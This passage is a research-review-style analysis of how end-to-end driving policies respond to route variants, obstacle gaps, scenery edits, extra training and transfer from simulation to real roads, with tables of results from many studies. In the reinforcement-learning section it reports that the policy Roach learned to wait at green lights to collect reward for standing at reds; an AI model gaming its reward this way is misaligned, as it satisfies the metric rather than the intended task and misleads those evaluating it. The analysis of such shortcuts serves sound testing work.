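Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the policies match familiar CARLA patterns and do not reason about which parts of the road are free. The results with the cones, the mailbox and the custom obstacles all fit this conclusion. So does an experiment from the PlanT 2.0 study, in which they removed the lane map from the planner's input. The planner's success rate on Bench2Drive was 84.9% without the map and 83.8% with it, a difference well within the variation between training seeds. A planner that worked out where it could drive should need information about where the road is. Gerstenecker and colleagues suspect that many CARLA scenarios can be solved without any awareness of the surroundings.

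Other results show that the policies do more than recognise exact patterns. A policy that did only that would not brake for a deer, yet the four policies lost only 7.2% when braking for unfamiliar things. Some of them also respond to the width of a gap. When Bulat and colleagues moved two parked cars closer together, TFv6 attempted the gap in at least half of its runs until it narrowed to about 2.82 m, and it stopped getting through cleanly at almost the same width, 2.84 m. For TransFuser++ the two widths were 2.67 and 2.79 m. The uncertainty intervals around TFv6's figures are about half a metre wide, but only the gap between the parked cars changed, so recognising the cars cannot explain the decision.

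The width a policy needs also depends on what stands on either side:

| Policy | Narrowest clean gap between two parked cars | Narrowest clean gap between a vending machine and street barriers |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 3.38 m | 2.44 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.51 m | 2.85 m |

SimLingo needs a gap almost a metre wider between parked cars, while HiP-AD needs a narrower one. The two series also differ in layout, so the objects may not explain the whole difference. But a policy that measured only the free space should need similar widths in both.

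The evidence best supports the narrower claim that some policies have learned how much room they need around the objects in their training data, and that this knowledge transfers poorly to other objects. That would explain why TransFuser++ always stopped when the gap between parked cars was too narrow, yet drove into large custom obstacles. A tester could check this by building the same series of narrowing gaps twice, once from familiar objects and once from unfamiliar objects of the same size and shape. Stopping at the same width in both series would show that the policy responds to free space, while stopping only between the familiar objects would show that it depends on recognising them.

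### Later scores on Fail2Drive

Developers have since tested newer policies on the same routes. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, collect most of the scores, and Zhong and colleagues report their own:

| Policy | Success, base | Success, variants | Relative change in success | Combined score, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% | 78.3 |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.6% | 74.9 |
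| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.3% | 74.8 |
| RoG-DAgger | 80.0% | 66.0% | −17.5% | 70.1 |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | −29.8% | 65.6 |
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17.2% | 65.5 |

Absolute scores have improved. The best of the original seven policies succeeded on 61.1% of the variants, and BridgeDrive now succeeds on 75.0%. But the relative drop has hardly changed, averaging 21.3% for these six policies compared with 22.8% for the original seven. Much of the progress has therefore come from better driving in general, which helps on both routes of a pair.

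BLUE gives SimLingo a small network that decides at each moment whether the model should produce a description in words before it acts. This raised success by 4.7 points on the base routes and 4.0 points on the variants, so the gap between them barely changed.

A policy can also have a high total score despite a serious fault. BridgeDrive leads the table, but in the tests by Bulat and colleagues it never stopped at a blocked gap and had the lowest decision accuracy of all the policies, 0.26. Only ten of Fail2Drive's 100 variants, the blocked roads and the walls, require the car to wait at a closed road, so a policy that never waits there can still succeed on up to 90% of the variants.

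RoG-DAgger is SimLingo with further training on situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to, with an expert showing how to avoid or recover from them. Zhong and colleagues also replaced the language model inside SimLingo, though they found that this made little difference in early tests. Success on the variants rose from 55% to 66%, and the combined score changed as follows:

| Category | SimLingo | RoG-DAgger |
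|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 31.2 | 62.0 |
| Visual, longitudinal | 71.1 | 81.2 |
| Visual, lateral | 45.9 | 51.3 |
| Robustness | 86.8 | 80.7 |

The new policy succeeded on 80% of the fully blocked roads, although the extra training did not include that scenario. It still hit most of the walls and succeeded on only 30% of the routes with custom obstacles. The extra training also seems to have made it react more to things that don't matter. In the robustness category, it passed 24 of 25 base routes but only 20 variants. Its success rate fell from 100% to 60% when there was a construction site beside the road. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it has become too cautious near construction sites and sometimes runs out of time.

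## Do buildings and background scenery affect decisions?

If a network memorises landmarks, as Holtz and colleagues suspect BevAD does, those landmarks are likely to include buildings. Yet hardly any published test changes only the buildings and measures what the policy does. One reason is that CARLA treats buildings as part of the static map, so a tester can add a bench to a running simulation but can't swap a house for a row of trees. When testing InterFuser, Yousefizadeh and colleagues had to drop a metamorphic relation that replaced background buildings with trees, because it required modifying the map. Their 2024 study had already left out the same relation.

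The tests used CARLA 0.9.10.1. Newer versions can hide the buildings in some towns, but this leaves bare ground and open sky. A policy might fail there because it relied on a landmark that is now hidden, or because it never saw such an empty street in training.

### Ways to change the scenery

Rebuilding the map gives the tester the most control. The road network has its own OpenDRIVE file, so a tester can replace the buildings in the game engine's editor without moving any lanes. The new buildings still cast different shadows and produce different lidar echoes, and they may block the view of different things. If a lower building reveals a car on a side street two seconds earlier, the policy should brake earlier, and that change is not evidence that it had memorised the old building as a landmark. The replacement therefore needs the same outline as the original, and overcast weather helps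 to keep the shadows weak.

Generative models can redraw the scenery in a camera image without access to the map, but they may alter more than the tester asked for. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore adds a validator that checks for changes to the road itself. The edited images can also look unrealistic. When people rated the edited driving scenes of Liang and colleagues, the mean rating was 3.61 and 64.5% of cases scored above neutral, but some raters found the images blurry and unnaturally smooth. Editing the camera image leaves the lidar scan unchanged, so a policy that uses both may receive contradictory inputs.

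A tester can also reconstruct a real street in 3D from recorded images. Gaussian splatting represents the street as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs, from which a program can render views that no camera recorded. *Ego2Flow* (2026) describes Cam2Sim, a system that combines this technique with working CARLA scenes. *DecoupleGS* (2026) uses Gaussian splatting for closed-loop tests, in which a program renders images of the car's surroundings, passes them to the policy, moves the car along the planned path and lets the other vehicles respond.

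*DecoupleGS* separates the vehicles from the static background, so a tester can move a car without changing the street. The background includes both the road and the buildings, so to replace a building, the tester would have to cut it out and invent whatever stood behind it. The reconstruction itself may also affect the policy. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) stresses that rendered images must stay close to the real scenes to be reliable in closed-loop tests. The right baseline for an edited reconstruction is therefore the unedited one, not the original recording.

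### DeepRoad and its snow

The first tests of this kind changed the weather, which alters the whole scene at once. In *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the team used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. They trained it on recordings of highway driving and on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain. It then redrew the highway frames in the new weather, and three networks predicted a steering angle for the original and the redrawn version of each frame. The table gives the number of frames in which the two angles differed by more than the stated limit:

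| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

The team suggests that Autumn did worst because it doesn't use earlier frames the way Chauffeur does. The problem could also be its input. Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent motion between successive images, so if the generator draws the rain slightly differently in each frame, Autumn receives motion that never happened. Its count for rain is the same at both limits, so every flagged angle was off by more than 40°. Errors that large look more like a response to faulty input than to rain. The team judged image quality only by eye.

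### The digital-twin study

*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) came closer to testing scenery. It tested DAVE-2, a nine-layer network that predicts a steering angle from camera images, on crash recordings from the Udacity simulator. One of its metamorphic relations requires the predicted steering angle to stay within an error margin when the background changes slightly but the lane's direction and angle stay the same. Two others add snow or narrow the lane.

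The team edited the pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, a model that can redraw an existing picture according to a text prompt. They set the edit strength to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of each picture should have stayed the same. They don't describe using a mask to confine the changes to the background.

The paper gives no value for the error margin and no count of broken relations. It reports how well each relation predicted crashes:

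| Edit | Alarms before a crash | Alarms in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Altered background | 137 of 196 (70%) | 77 of 480 (16%) |
| Snow | 141 of 196 (72%) | 72 of 480 (15%) |
| Narrower lane | 135 of 196 (69%) | 87 of 480 (18%) |

If each alarm marks a broken relation, changing the background often changed the steering, mostly when the car was already about to crash. This would fit the idea that a policy is easier to sway when it is close to making a different decision. Without knowing the margin, however, we can't tell whether the steering changed by one degree or by thirty.

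Snow, a narrower lane and a new background are very different changes, but the three rows show almost the same number of alarms. The same model redrew the picture each time, so the redrawing itself, rather than the requested change, may have caused many of the alarms. The paper reports only one safeguard for image quality, a list of unwanted properties in the prompt, such as "distorted" and "cartoonish". The program is also supposed to reject pictures outside the intended driving conditions, but the paper doesn't report how many it rejected.

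Even if the result were reliable, it would apply to the whole background, which can include trees and sky as well as buildings. Neither this study nor DeepRoad measures how a building alone affects steering or decisions such as whether to stop or change lanes.

### Separating scenery from artefacts

Editing an image may leave *artefacts*, such as smeared textures or false edges, and may also change the light. Either can mislead a policy, even if the building itself has no effect.

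*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how six driving policies responded to two kinds of edits to real camera images in an open-loop test. One edit removed a pedestrian and filled in the gap, and the other gave the whole image a night-like appearance. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all of the original images, 8.5% of the images with the pedestrian removed, and 89.9% of the night-like images.

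To measure the artefacts, they pasted filled-in patches onto empty road. The patches had only 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. This suggests that artefacts matter little in small edits, but they may matter more when the edit covers a building, which can take up a large part of the image, or in the digital-twin study, which redrew entire frames.

Light had a much larger effect. On images from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives in Boston and Singapore, removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as making the scene look like night. In the dark version, planned speed rose by 37% for DiffusionDrive, 16% for SimLingo and 12% for LTF, a relative of TransFuser. It fell by 8% for DiffusionDriveV2, the only policy that also used lidar.

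Yang, Huang and colleagues assume that light shouldn't affect the right decision. That is debatable, since one of the relations applied to InterFuser requires the car to slow down at night, but speeding up is hard to defend under either view. Their edit also adds noise and a blue tint, so it doesn't isolate the effect of darkness. The result means that in tests of scenery, even a perfectly drawn building could change a plan through its shadow or brightness.

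A controlled test would compare four versions of each image:

1. The original.
2. A sham edit, in which the generative model redraws the building as the same building.
3. The real edit, in which the same model, at the same strength, draws a different building with the same outline.
4. The original with its brightness and colours adjusted to match the real edit.

The tester would paste the original road, signs and road users back into every version, so only the scenery differs. Suppose the real edit moves the planned path by 0.40 m on average. If the sham edit moves it by 0.35 m, most of the effect comes from the redrawing. If the sham edit and the adjusted original each move it by only 0.05 m, the building is the likely cause. Testing several replacement buildings per scene would show whether the policy depends on the original building or is disturbed by anything new in its place.

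For closed-loop tests, the replacement must also look the same from one frame to the next. A rebuilt map ensures this without a generative model, so it is the better choice once the tester has found promising cases with edited images.

### Causal tests that leave the scenery alone

Other researchers leave the scenery unchanged when they study whether planners rely on the wrong things. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests a planner in CARLA by removing one input at a time. Removing the grid of features that represents the surroundings lowered the driving score from 95.3 to 51.7. The grid combines the road, other vehicles and everything else the sensors pick up, so the drop doesn't show how much the buildings contribute.

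Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, examined individual objects. They used SparseDrive, which represents each detected road user or obstacle as a set of numbers called a *query*. They set one query at a time to zero, reran only the planning part of the network, and measured the relative change in the planned path. They then estimated whether the object could physically matter:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω.

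Here c is the detector's confidence, π is the object's overlap with the car's path, τ rises as a collision gets closer in time, and ω is a weight for the type of object. In its simplest form, their score for misplaced reliance multiplies the object's influence, scaled from 0 to 1, by (1 − ρ). An object with an influence of 0.8 and a ρ of 0.1 scores 0.72, above their threshold of 0.5. An object with the same influence but a ρ of 0.7 counts as relevant, so their program never flags it.

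In 81 frames from nuScenes, removing a relevant object changed the plan by 0.046 on average, about 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one (0.005). But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner sometimes relies on an irrelevant object as much as on a relevant one. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because each frame contains about 40 irrelevant objects, and the largest of 40 effects will be well above their average.

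The paper mentions a building's façade as a possible shortcut but includes no test that edits one. SparseDrive has no queries for buildings, and the features it extracts from the images stay the same throughout the test. Any influence a building has through those features would therefore be present in both plans and cancel out when they are compared.

They did plant shortcuts in a simple artificial planner, which braked for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine. Of the objects their method flagged, 95% were planted shortcuts (precision), and it found 89% of all the planted shortcuts (recall). Flagging objects by influence alone had a precision of only 34%, because it also flagged vehicles and pedestrians that the planner was right to brake for. This is good evidence that the method can find a known shortcut among separate objects, but the test doesn't show whether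 real planners brake for billboards.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, start from the assumption that context misleads planners and try to remove its influence during training. In their example, braking traffic appears mostly at intersections, so a network may learn to slow down at every intersection, even an empty one. Their remedy approximates a standard formula from causal statistics:

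P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z).

Y is the plan, S is what the network perceives and Z is the context. The formula weights each context by how common it is overall, not by how common it is when S = s. Suppose an expert brakes in 90% of moments at intersections and 10% elsewhere, whether or not a parked van is in view. If 75% of the moments with a van are at intersections, the expert brakes in 70% of them, so the van appears to be a reason to brake. If intersections make up 20% of all driving, the adjusted figure is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, with or without the van.

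The recordings have no context labels, so the team approximates the contexts. They run a trained VAD planner over all its training data and sort its internal features into 19 clusters: ten for objects, three for map elements and six for the behaviour of road users. None is specifically for buildings. They train a new network with added modules that use these clusters to filter out the influence of context.

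| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, all scenes | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Path error, turns | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Path error with the car's speed set to zero in the input | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Success rate on Bench2Drive | 14.2% | 19.4% |

Tang and colleagues think these results suggest that the network relies less on shortcuts, but it may just be a better planner. With the false speed, its error grew about ninefold, nearly the same factor as VAD-tiny's. None of the tests changes the scenery while keeping the traffic and road the same. Running both networks on real and sham edits of the same buildings would show whether the training makes plans less dependent on scenery.

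## Does training on more varied routes reduce sensitivity?

Policies can learn to respond to a place when the same scenario always occurs in the same few spots. An obvious remedy is to record the scenario in many more places. Holtz and colleagues did this for BevAD, and the network's average driving improved a great deal. They did not measure whether its decisions also became less dependent on location, signs or scenery.

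### What 8,000 extra routes did for BevAD

Holtz and colleagues combined the routes that SimLingo's developers had used with 8,000 routes from their own generator. From this pool they made five training sets, each containing all the routes in the previous set and about twice as large. The mix of scenarios stayed the same, so larger sets had more examples of each scenario but no new types of scenario.

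They trained two planners on each set. One outputs a single plan. The other is a *diffusion planner*, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a plan over several steps. Different starting numbers can produce different plans, so this planner can learn both waiting and pulling out as options without blending them.

The single-plan version did slightly better with little data. Both versions improved with every doubling, but the single-plan version's gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes. The diffusion planner kept gaining at a steady rate up to the largest set. The table compares its success rates on Bench2Drive with and without the extra routes:

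| Skill | Original routes | With 8,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| All 220 routes | 55.3% | 72.7% |
| Merging | 55.8% | 71.7% |
| Overtaking | 53.3% | 74.1% |
| Emergency braking | 63.3% | 75.6% |
| Giving way | 46.7% | 76.7% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 75.4% |

The published rates for giving way are consistent with only ten test routes, so the 30-point gain there would amount to three routes. The overall gain of 17 points is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2 to 3 points. The size of the gain depends somewhat on the baseline, though. A diffusion planner trained on the original routes reached 59.4% when Holtz and colleagues kept the image-processing part of the network fixed while the planner learned to plan.

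The larger sets contain both more places and more driving, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of volume. A control would add the same amount of new driving on the original routes. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) made a similar comparison with a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will continue. Training on a mix of two datasets reduced the model's "surprise" at unseen scenes by 16.5% compared with training on the same number of scenarios from one dataset. But the test scenes came from Argoverse 2, which only the mix included, so the gain may come from familiarity with that dataset rather than from variety. The result also concerns predictions, not driving decisions.

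### Why shifting the viewpoint teaches recovery

Random shifts and rotations had an even larger effect than the extra routes, raising the success rate of a single-plan BevAD from 33.64% to 57.43%.

The expert keeps the car in the middle of its lane, so on a straight road the lane's centre is almost always directly ahead. A network can fit these recordings by planning straight ahead, without using the lane's position. But once the car has drifted left, that plan keeps it there, and any error in its heading takes it further from the centre.

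Holtz and colleagues break this link by shifting and turning the grid that represents the surroundings, then moving the correct path by the same amount. Turning the grid by 10 degrees moves a path that ran straight ahead 3.5 m to the side at a distance of 20 m. The network must find the lane in the grid to plan this path correctly. When the car later drifts half a metre to the left, the lane appears half a metre further right, as it did in many training examples, and the planned path leads back to the lane.

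The network uses each camera's position to build the grid, so the method can change those positions in the calculation without new images. Earlier methods altered the camera images themselves, which is difficult with six cameras.

Kieto traces the idea of shifted and rotated views to PilotNet, an early NVIDIA network that steered from camera images. Kieto instead started each recording up to 0.25 m to the side of the lane's centre and up to 3 degrees off its direction, so the data included some small corrections by the expert. The trained policy recovered from some large deviations, but Kieto did not measure how often, or train a version without the random starts for comparison.

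Shifted views should make a policy less sensitive to small changes in the car's position, which are one reason a moved route can end differently. But they can't add situations the expert never encountered. PlanT 2.0 was also trained with random shifts and rotations, yet it still planned to drive into oncoming traffic when the car stood at an angle beside an obstacle. To measure the effect on flips, a tester could move each route's starting point sideways by 0.25 m and compare BevAD trained with and without shifted views.

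### Why a better average is not enough

BevAD's higher success rate does not show that fewer of its decisions flip between matched routes. Even a measured fall in the flip rate could be misleading, because a higher success rate can lower it on its own. If the outcomes on a route and its variant were unrelated, a policy with a 55% success rate on both would flip on 49.5% of pairs, and one with a 73% success rate on both would flip on 39.4%.

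Bench2Drive is also a poor test of unfamiliar places. Its official training set covers all 44 scenarios in 12 towns and 23 kinds of weather, according to Zhang and colleagues. BevAD did not use that set, but its generator covers every CARLA town. Holtz and colleagues describe no step that excludes places near the test routes, so some of the 8,000 routes may pass through the same junctions as the test routes.

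A newer version of Bench2Drive has 220 new routes but the same 44 types of scenario. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for three policies on both versions. The success rate of AutoMoT, a policy that includes a language model, fell from 75.45% on the old version to 66.36% on the new one. SimLingo's rose from 67.27% to 70.45% and TransFuser++'s from 67.27% to 70.00%. If all three had memorised the old routes, they should all have done worse on the new ones, unless the new routes are easier. AutoMoT's drop is uncertain, because Ling and colleagues list a success rate of only 70.00% for it on the old version. The comparison does not include BevAD.

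Fail2Drive has the matched pairs that Bench2Drive lacks. BevAD's success rate falls by 17.6% on the variants, compared with 30.6% for SimLingo, which did not train on the extra routes. But BevAD also has six cameras to SimLingo's one. HiP-AD, which has six cameras and did not train on the extra routes, falls by 19.8%, so BevAD's result is not unusual. A version of BevAD trained only on the original routes is still needed for comparison. Testing it on all 200 Fail2Drive routes with three seeds would take 600 runs.

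The improvement may also be only partial. Moving a scenario around the map weakens the link between a particular building and braking, but CARLA's construction site looks much the same wherever the generator puts it, so the cones and the closed lane still appear together on the extra routes.

BevAD's remaining faults suggest that it still relies on some shortcuts. It ran a red light in 19% of its unsuccessful runs on Bench2Drive. In one example, it did so after pedestrians had finished crossing, and Holtz and colleagues suspect causal confusion.

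### Tests before and after extra training

Three studies come closer to measuring sensitivity directly. In the first, training on bent roads reduced LaneGCN's off-road forecasts, but this was shown only in an open-loop test that used the same bend shapes as the training.

RoG-DAgger provides the best closed-loop driving evidence that more varied training reduces sensitivity. Its success rate was 11 points higher than SimLingo's on the Fail2Drive variants but less than one point higher on the base routes, so the gap between base routes and variants narrowed. But its new language model may have contributed to this improvement, and the policy became more sensitive to construction sites beside the road.

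The third study, by Bulat and colleagues, tested a warehouse robot instead of a car. They narrowed the gap in an aisle step by step and left the next aisle open as a detour. The original navigation network, X-Mobility, got through cleanly in 40 of the 115 runs where the gap was wide enough, and stopped at blocked gaps in only one of the three series. After further training, two versions of the network passed more gaps cleanly but never stopped at a blocked one. The simulator repeats runs exactly, so simulator noise can't explain the change.

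The extra training made the robot more likely to go, even when the gap was blocked. Counting only clean passes would have shown an improvement, because going is correct when the gap is wide. Route variants used for training therefore need to include cases where the car should stop as well as cases where it should continue.

### Other remedies

**Changing the expert.** More routes cannot correct a fault that the expert repeats on all of them. For example, the expert hit a vending machine in every run. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which learned from that expert's drives, also hit it every time, while HiP-AD, which learned from a different expert called Think2Drive, often passed it cleanly.

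Factors other than the expert also matter, since TransFuser++ also learned from PDM-Lite but hit the machine in only three of its 36 runs. It passed cleanly in eight and refused to pass in the other 25. The braking experiment by Zimmerlin and colleagues is better evidence, because they changed the expert itself. Neither study shows what happens when the expert drives the same route in several ways, which would be the most direct remedy for a policy that has learned one fixed manoeuvre.

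**Reinforcement learning.** A policy that learns by trial and error encounters the results of its own mistakes, so it should get more practice at recovering from them. In CaRL, Jaeger and colleagues reward the policy mainly for completing the route and end the attempt after a collision. Increasing training from 10 million to 300 million samples, with larger batches, raised the driving score from 31 to 64 on a benchmark of 36 long routes. The rule-based PDM-Lite scored 73. The CaRL scores are averages for a planner that receives the simulator's true state instead of sensor data. The test didn't compare matched variants of the same route, so the scores don't show whether the policy became less sensitive to small changes.

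Reinforcement learning can also create shortcuts. Under an older reward, the policy Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights. It received a steady reward for standing still at red lights, and lights in CARLA are red most of the time, so it could collect a lot of reward by waiting for the next red. The simpler reward in CaRL removes this incentive because it is based on route completion, which a stationary car cannot increase.

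*DriveZero* (2026) also reports high averages from reinforcement learning. Its planner, which receives the true positions of objects, scored 95.8 on NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. That test does not measure whether changing a sign or building would change the plan.

**Language-model pretraining.** A network that has learned from large amounts of text and images might recognise objects that never appear in CARLA, such as a hay bale or a deer. Gerstenecker and colleagues concluded from SimLingo's large drop on Fail2Drive that such pretraining alone does not necessarily help. But they were comparing networks with different designs. Training the same network twice, once from the pretrained weights and once from random ones, would be a stronger test.

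Ling and colleagues studied a related question, whether SimLingo drives better when it describes the scene in words before acting. On Bench2Drive, the descriptions improved the outcome on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. The success rate was 66.9% when SimLingo produced text at nearly every moment and 69.6% when it never did. The text therefore changed the outcome on many routes but did not improve driving overall.

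### When the test becomes training data

Training on a benchmark's own variants can raise a policy's score without making it less sensitive to other changes. For example, a network trained on Fail2Drive's printed walls may learn to stop for those pictures but still drive into a plain white lorry parked across the road. Fail2Drive therefore forbids training on its routes, scenarios or objects.

Developers can also adapt to a test without retraining a network. Huang and colleagues built a system around fixed driving networks, with tracked objects, programmed manoeuvres and a small language model that proposes which manoeuvre to use. AI coding agents studied records of its runs and revised the program. The table gives success rates on Fail2Drive, averaged over base routes and variants:

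| Policy | Network alone | With the system, before revision on Fail2Drive | After revision on Fail2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 64.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| SimLingo | 67.2% | 80.0% | 92.0% |

The middle column is the fairer measure of how the system handles unfamiliar situations. Almost half of SimLingo's total gain came after the developers had worked with the benchmark. Some of that later gain seems to be real progress, because the same revision also raised driving scores on Longest6, a benchmark the developers never used for revisions, from 44 to 52 for AutoMoT and from 39 to 47 for SimLingo. They also kept some Fail2Drive routes out of development, but a new route can still contain a familiar kind of change.

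A stricter test holds out whole types of variant. Suppose a developer trains a policy on construction sites with the cones removed. The tester can then check three things:

1. Does it change lanes at a new site with the cones removed? Success shows that it has not just memorised the training sites.
2. Does it change lanes when barrels replace the cones? Success shows that it can handle unfamiliar objects in a familiar layout.
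3. Does it change lanes when a fallen tree closes the lane? Success here is the best evidence that it responds to the blocked lane itself.

The developer should also train a second copy of the network on the same number of extra ordinary drives. If both copies improve equally on the third check, the variants helped no more than ordinary drives did. The tester should include roadside objects that need no reaction, since a policy could otherwise pass all three checks by changing lanes whenever it detects something unusual.

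Held-out variants lose their value if developers repeatedly use them to choose between versions of a policy. Gerstenecker and colleagues provide tools for building new scenarios and an expert that can record drives through them. A tester can therefore make one set of scenarios for development and keep another, with different types of change, for a single final test.

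## Do results from simulation hold on real roads?

Most closed-loop tests of route variants, including Fail2Drive, use a single simulator, CARLA. If a decision flip depends on how CARLA models tyres or draws asphalt, it may not happen in a real car. Testers can look for the same flip in another simulator, in recordings of real drives, or on a real road.

### When simulators disagree

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* compared three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, using three lane-keeping networks: DAVE-2, a vision transformer and a version of TCP. Each network had been trained on images from all three simulators, so none of the simulators was new to it. A drive failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the centre of its lane. On one 70 m road with three bends, the same network stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey.

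The team first searched for difficult roads in one simulator at a time. They then drove a sample of the failed roads five times in each of the other two simulators, and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 47% of the failures were valid. When the search instead ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads on which their results agreed, 70% of the failures were valid in the third. With an older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results, 65% were valid.

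The comparison favours the combined search because its failures had to recur in only five reruns, while those from a single simulator had to recur in ten. If a car fails on a road 90% of the time in every simulator, the failure has a 59% chance of recurring in all five reruns but only a 35% chance of recurring in all ten. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure, and the combined search improved it less consistently. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators did. The best pair also depended on the network. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of DAVE-2's failures were valid, but only about a quarter of TCP's were. BeamNG and Udacity worked much better for TCP, with 80% of failures valid.

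These percentages come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often the simulators disagree on ordinary roads. On 16 fixed test roads, all three networks stayed in their lane in every simulator, over ten runs each. The simulators seem to disagree mostly on roads of intermediate difficulty. The team suspects that differences between the simulated cars contribute, since Udacity's could not steer as sharply as the other two.

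A flip can disappear in a second simulator even if the policy has the same weakness there. Suppose a car leaves its lane on bends with a radius below 14 m in one simulator and below 17 m in another. A pair of roads with radii of 13 and 15 m produces a flip in the first simulator, but in the second the car fails on both. A tester who ran a range of bends in each simulator would see that the car leaves its lane on tight bends in both, and that only the limit differs.

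Agreement between simulators is still weaker evidence than a real drive. All three showed an asphalt road through green grass in sunny weather, so they could share unrealistic features.

### BevAD on recorded drives

Masking and compression greatly improved BevAD's driving in CARLA, but hardly changed its score on NAVSIM's recordings of real drives. Holtz and colleagues removed one at a time from the NAVSIM version:

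| Version of BevAD | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| With masking and compression | 86.6 |
| Without masking | 85.9 |
| Without compression | 85.6 |

In CARLA, the two together had raised the success rate by 21 percentage points. The NAVSIM score isn't directly comparable to that success rate because it gives partial credit for progress and comfort. The CARLA comparison also used the single-plan version of the planner, while the NAVSIM comparison used the diffusion planner.

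Even the direction of the NAVSIM result is uncertain, because Holtz and colleagues don't report how much it varies across training seeds. Poh and colleagues found that the gap between two versions of DiffusionDrive ranged from 5.4 to 6.6 points depending on which seeds they compared, so differences of 0.7 and 1.0 points could be partly due to chance.

The most important difference is that in NAVSIM the policy plans only once per scene. It receives one recorded moment and outputs a four-second path. NAVSIM then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy gets no new input after an error, so the error can't grow as it does in CARLA.

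Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, showed that a planner can score well on NAVSIM with little information about current traffic. They replaced the DrivoR planner's view of the scene with stored features from earlier drives past the same place. These features describe the road, but not the vehicles or the colour of the traffic light at the moment of the test.

| What the planner receives | NAVSIM score | Success rate on Bench2Drive |
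|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Stored features from earlier drives | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Neither | 72.9 | 2.4% |

All three versions also receive the car's motion and a navigation command. On NAVSIM, the motion often reveals what the human driver was about to do. For example, if the recorded car is already braking, the planner can keep braking without seeing the red light. On Bench2Drive, every route starts from a standstill, so the planner lacks this clue.

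Löwens and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test on the same 14 real scenes, using a simulator called RealEngine. When the planner made a single plan, the version with stored features scored 87.1 and the version with cameras scored 86.6. When the planner had to keep driving, the version with stored features scored 72.3 and the version with cameras scored 88.2. The sample is small, but both tests use the same places and scoring method, unlike a comparison of NAVSIM with CARLA.

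BevAD's small gains on NAVSIM therefore neither confirm nor refute its large gains in CARLA. A better test would run BevAD with and without compression in closed loop on reconstructed real streets, including streets far from its training data.

### Training in one city and driving in another

Moving to another city is a much larger change than varying a route, but it shows whether policies trained on real recordings also depend on location. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the camera-based network SparseDrive only on the Boston part of nuScenes, then tested it in three districts of Singapore. The average error of its planned path was 0.61 m in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 m in Singapore. The share of plans that led to a collision rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%.

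Not all of that increase is due to the change of country. Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive in both cities and tested it in areas excluded from training. Compared with the standard split, its path error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 m and its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%. Unfamiliar streets in the same cities therefore raised the collision rate about tenfold, although the path error grew far less than it did in Singapore.

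Removing a whole city from the training data also removes examples of how people drive there. In the Pittsburgh test by Poh and colleagues, two planners with sensors lost about 11 points, and a planner without sensors lost 3.3. The 3.3-point loss roughly indicates how much of the drop is due to the change in training data rather than to unfamiliar surroundings.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, ran a closed-loop test with a policy that receives nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges as data instead of camera images. For each city they used 3,200 recorded traffic scenes for training and 800 for testing, each nine seconds long. A policy that had learned from Boston drivers reached its goal in 42.25% of the Singapore scenes. One that had learned from Singapore drivers reached it in 55.49%, so most of the Boston policy's failures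 can't be blamed on the move. The table shows how the policies failed in the other city:

| Outcome | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road, no collision | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Collided, stayed on the road | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Left the road and collided | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 63.3% |

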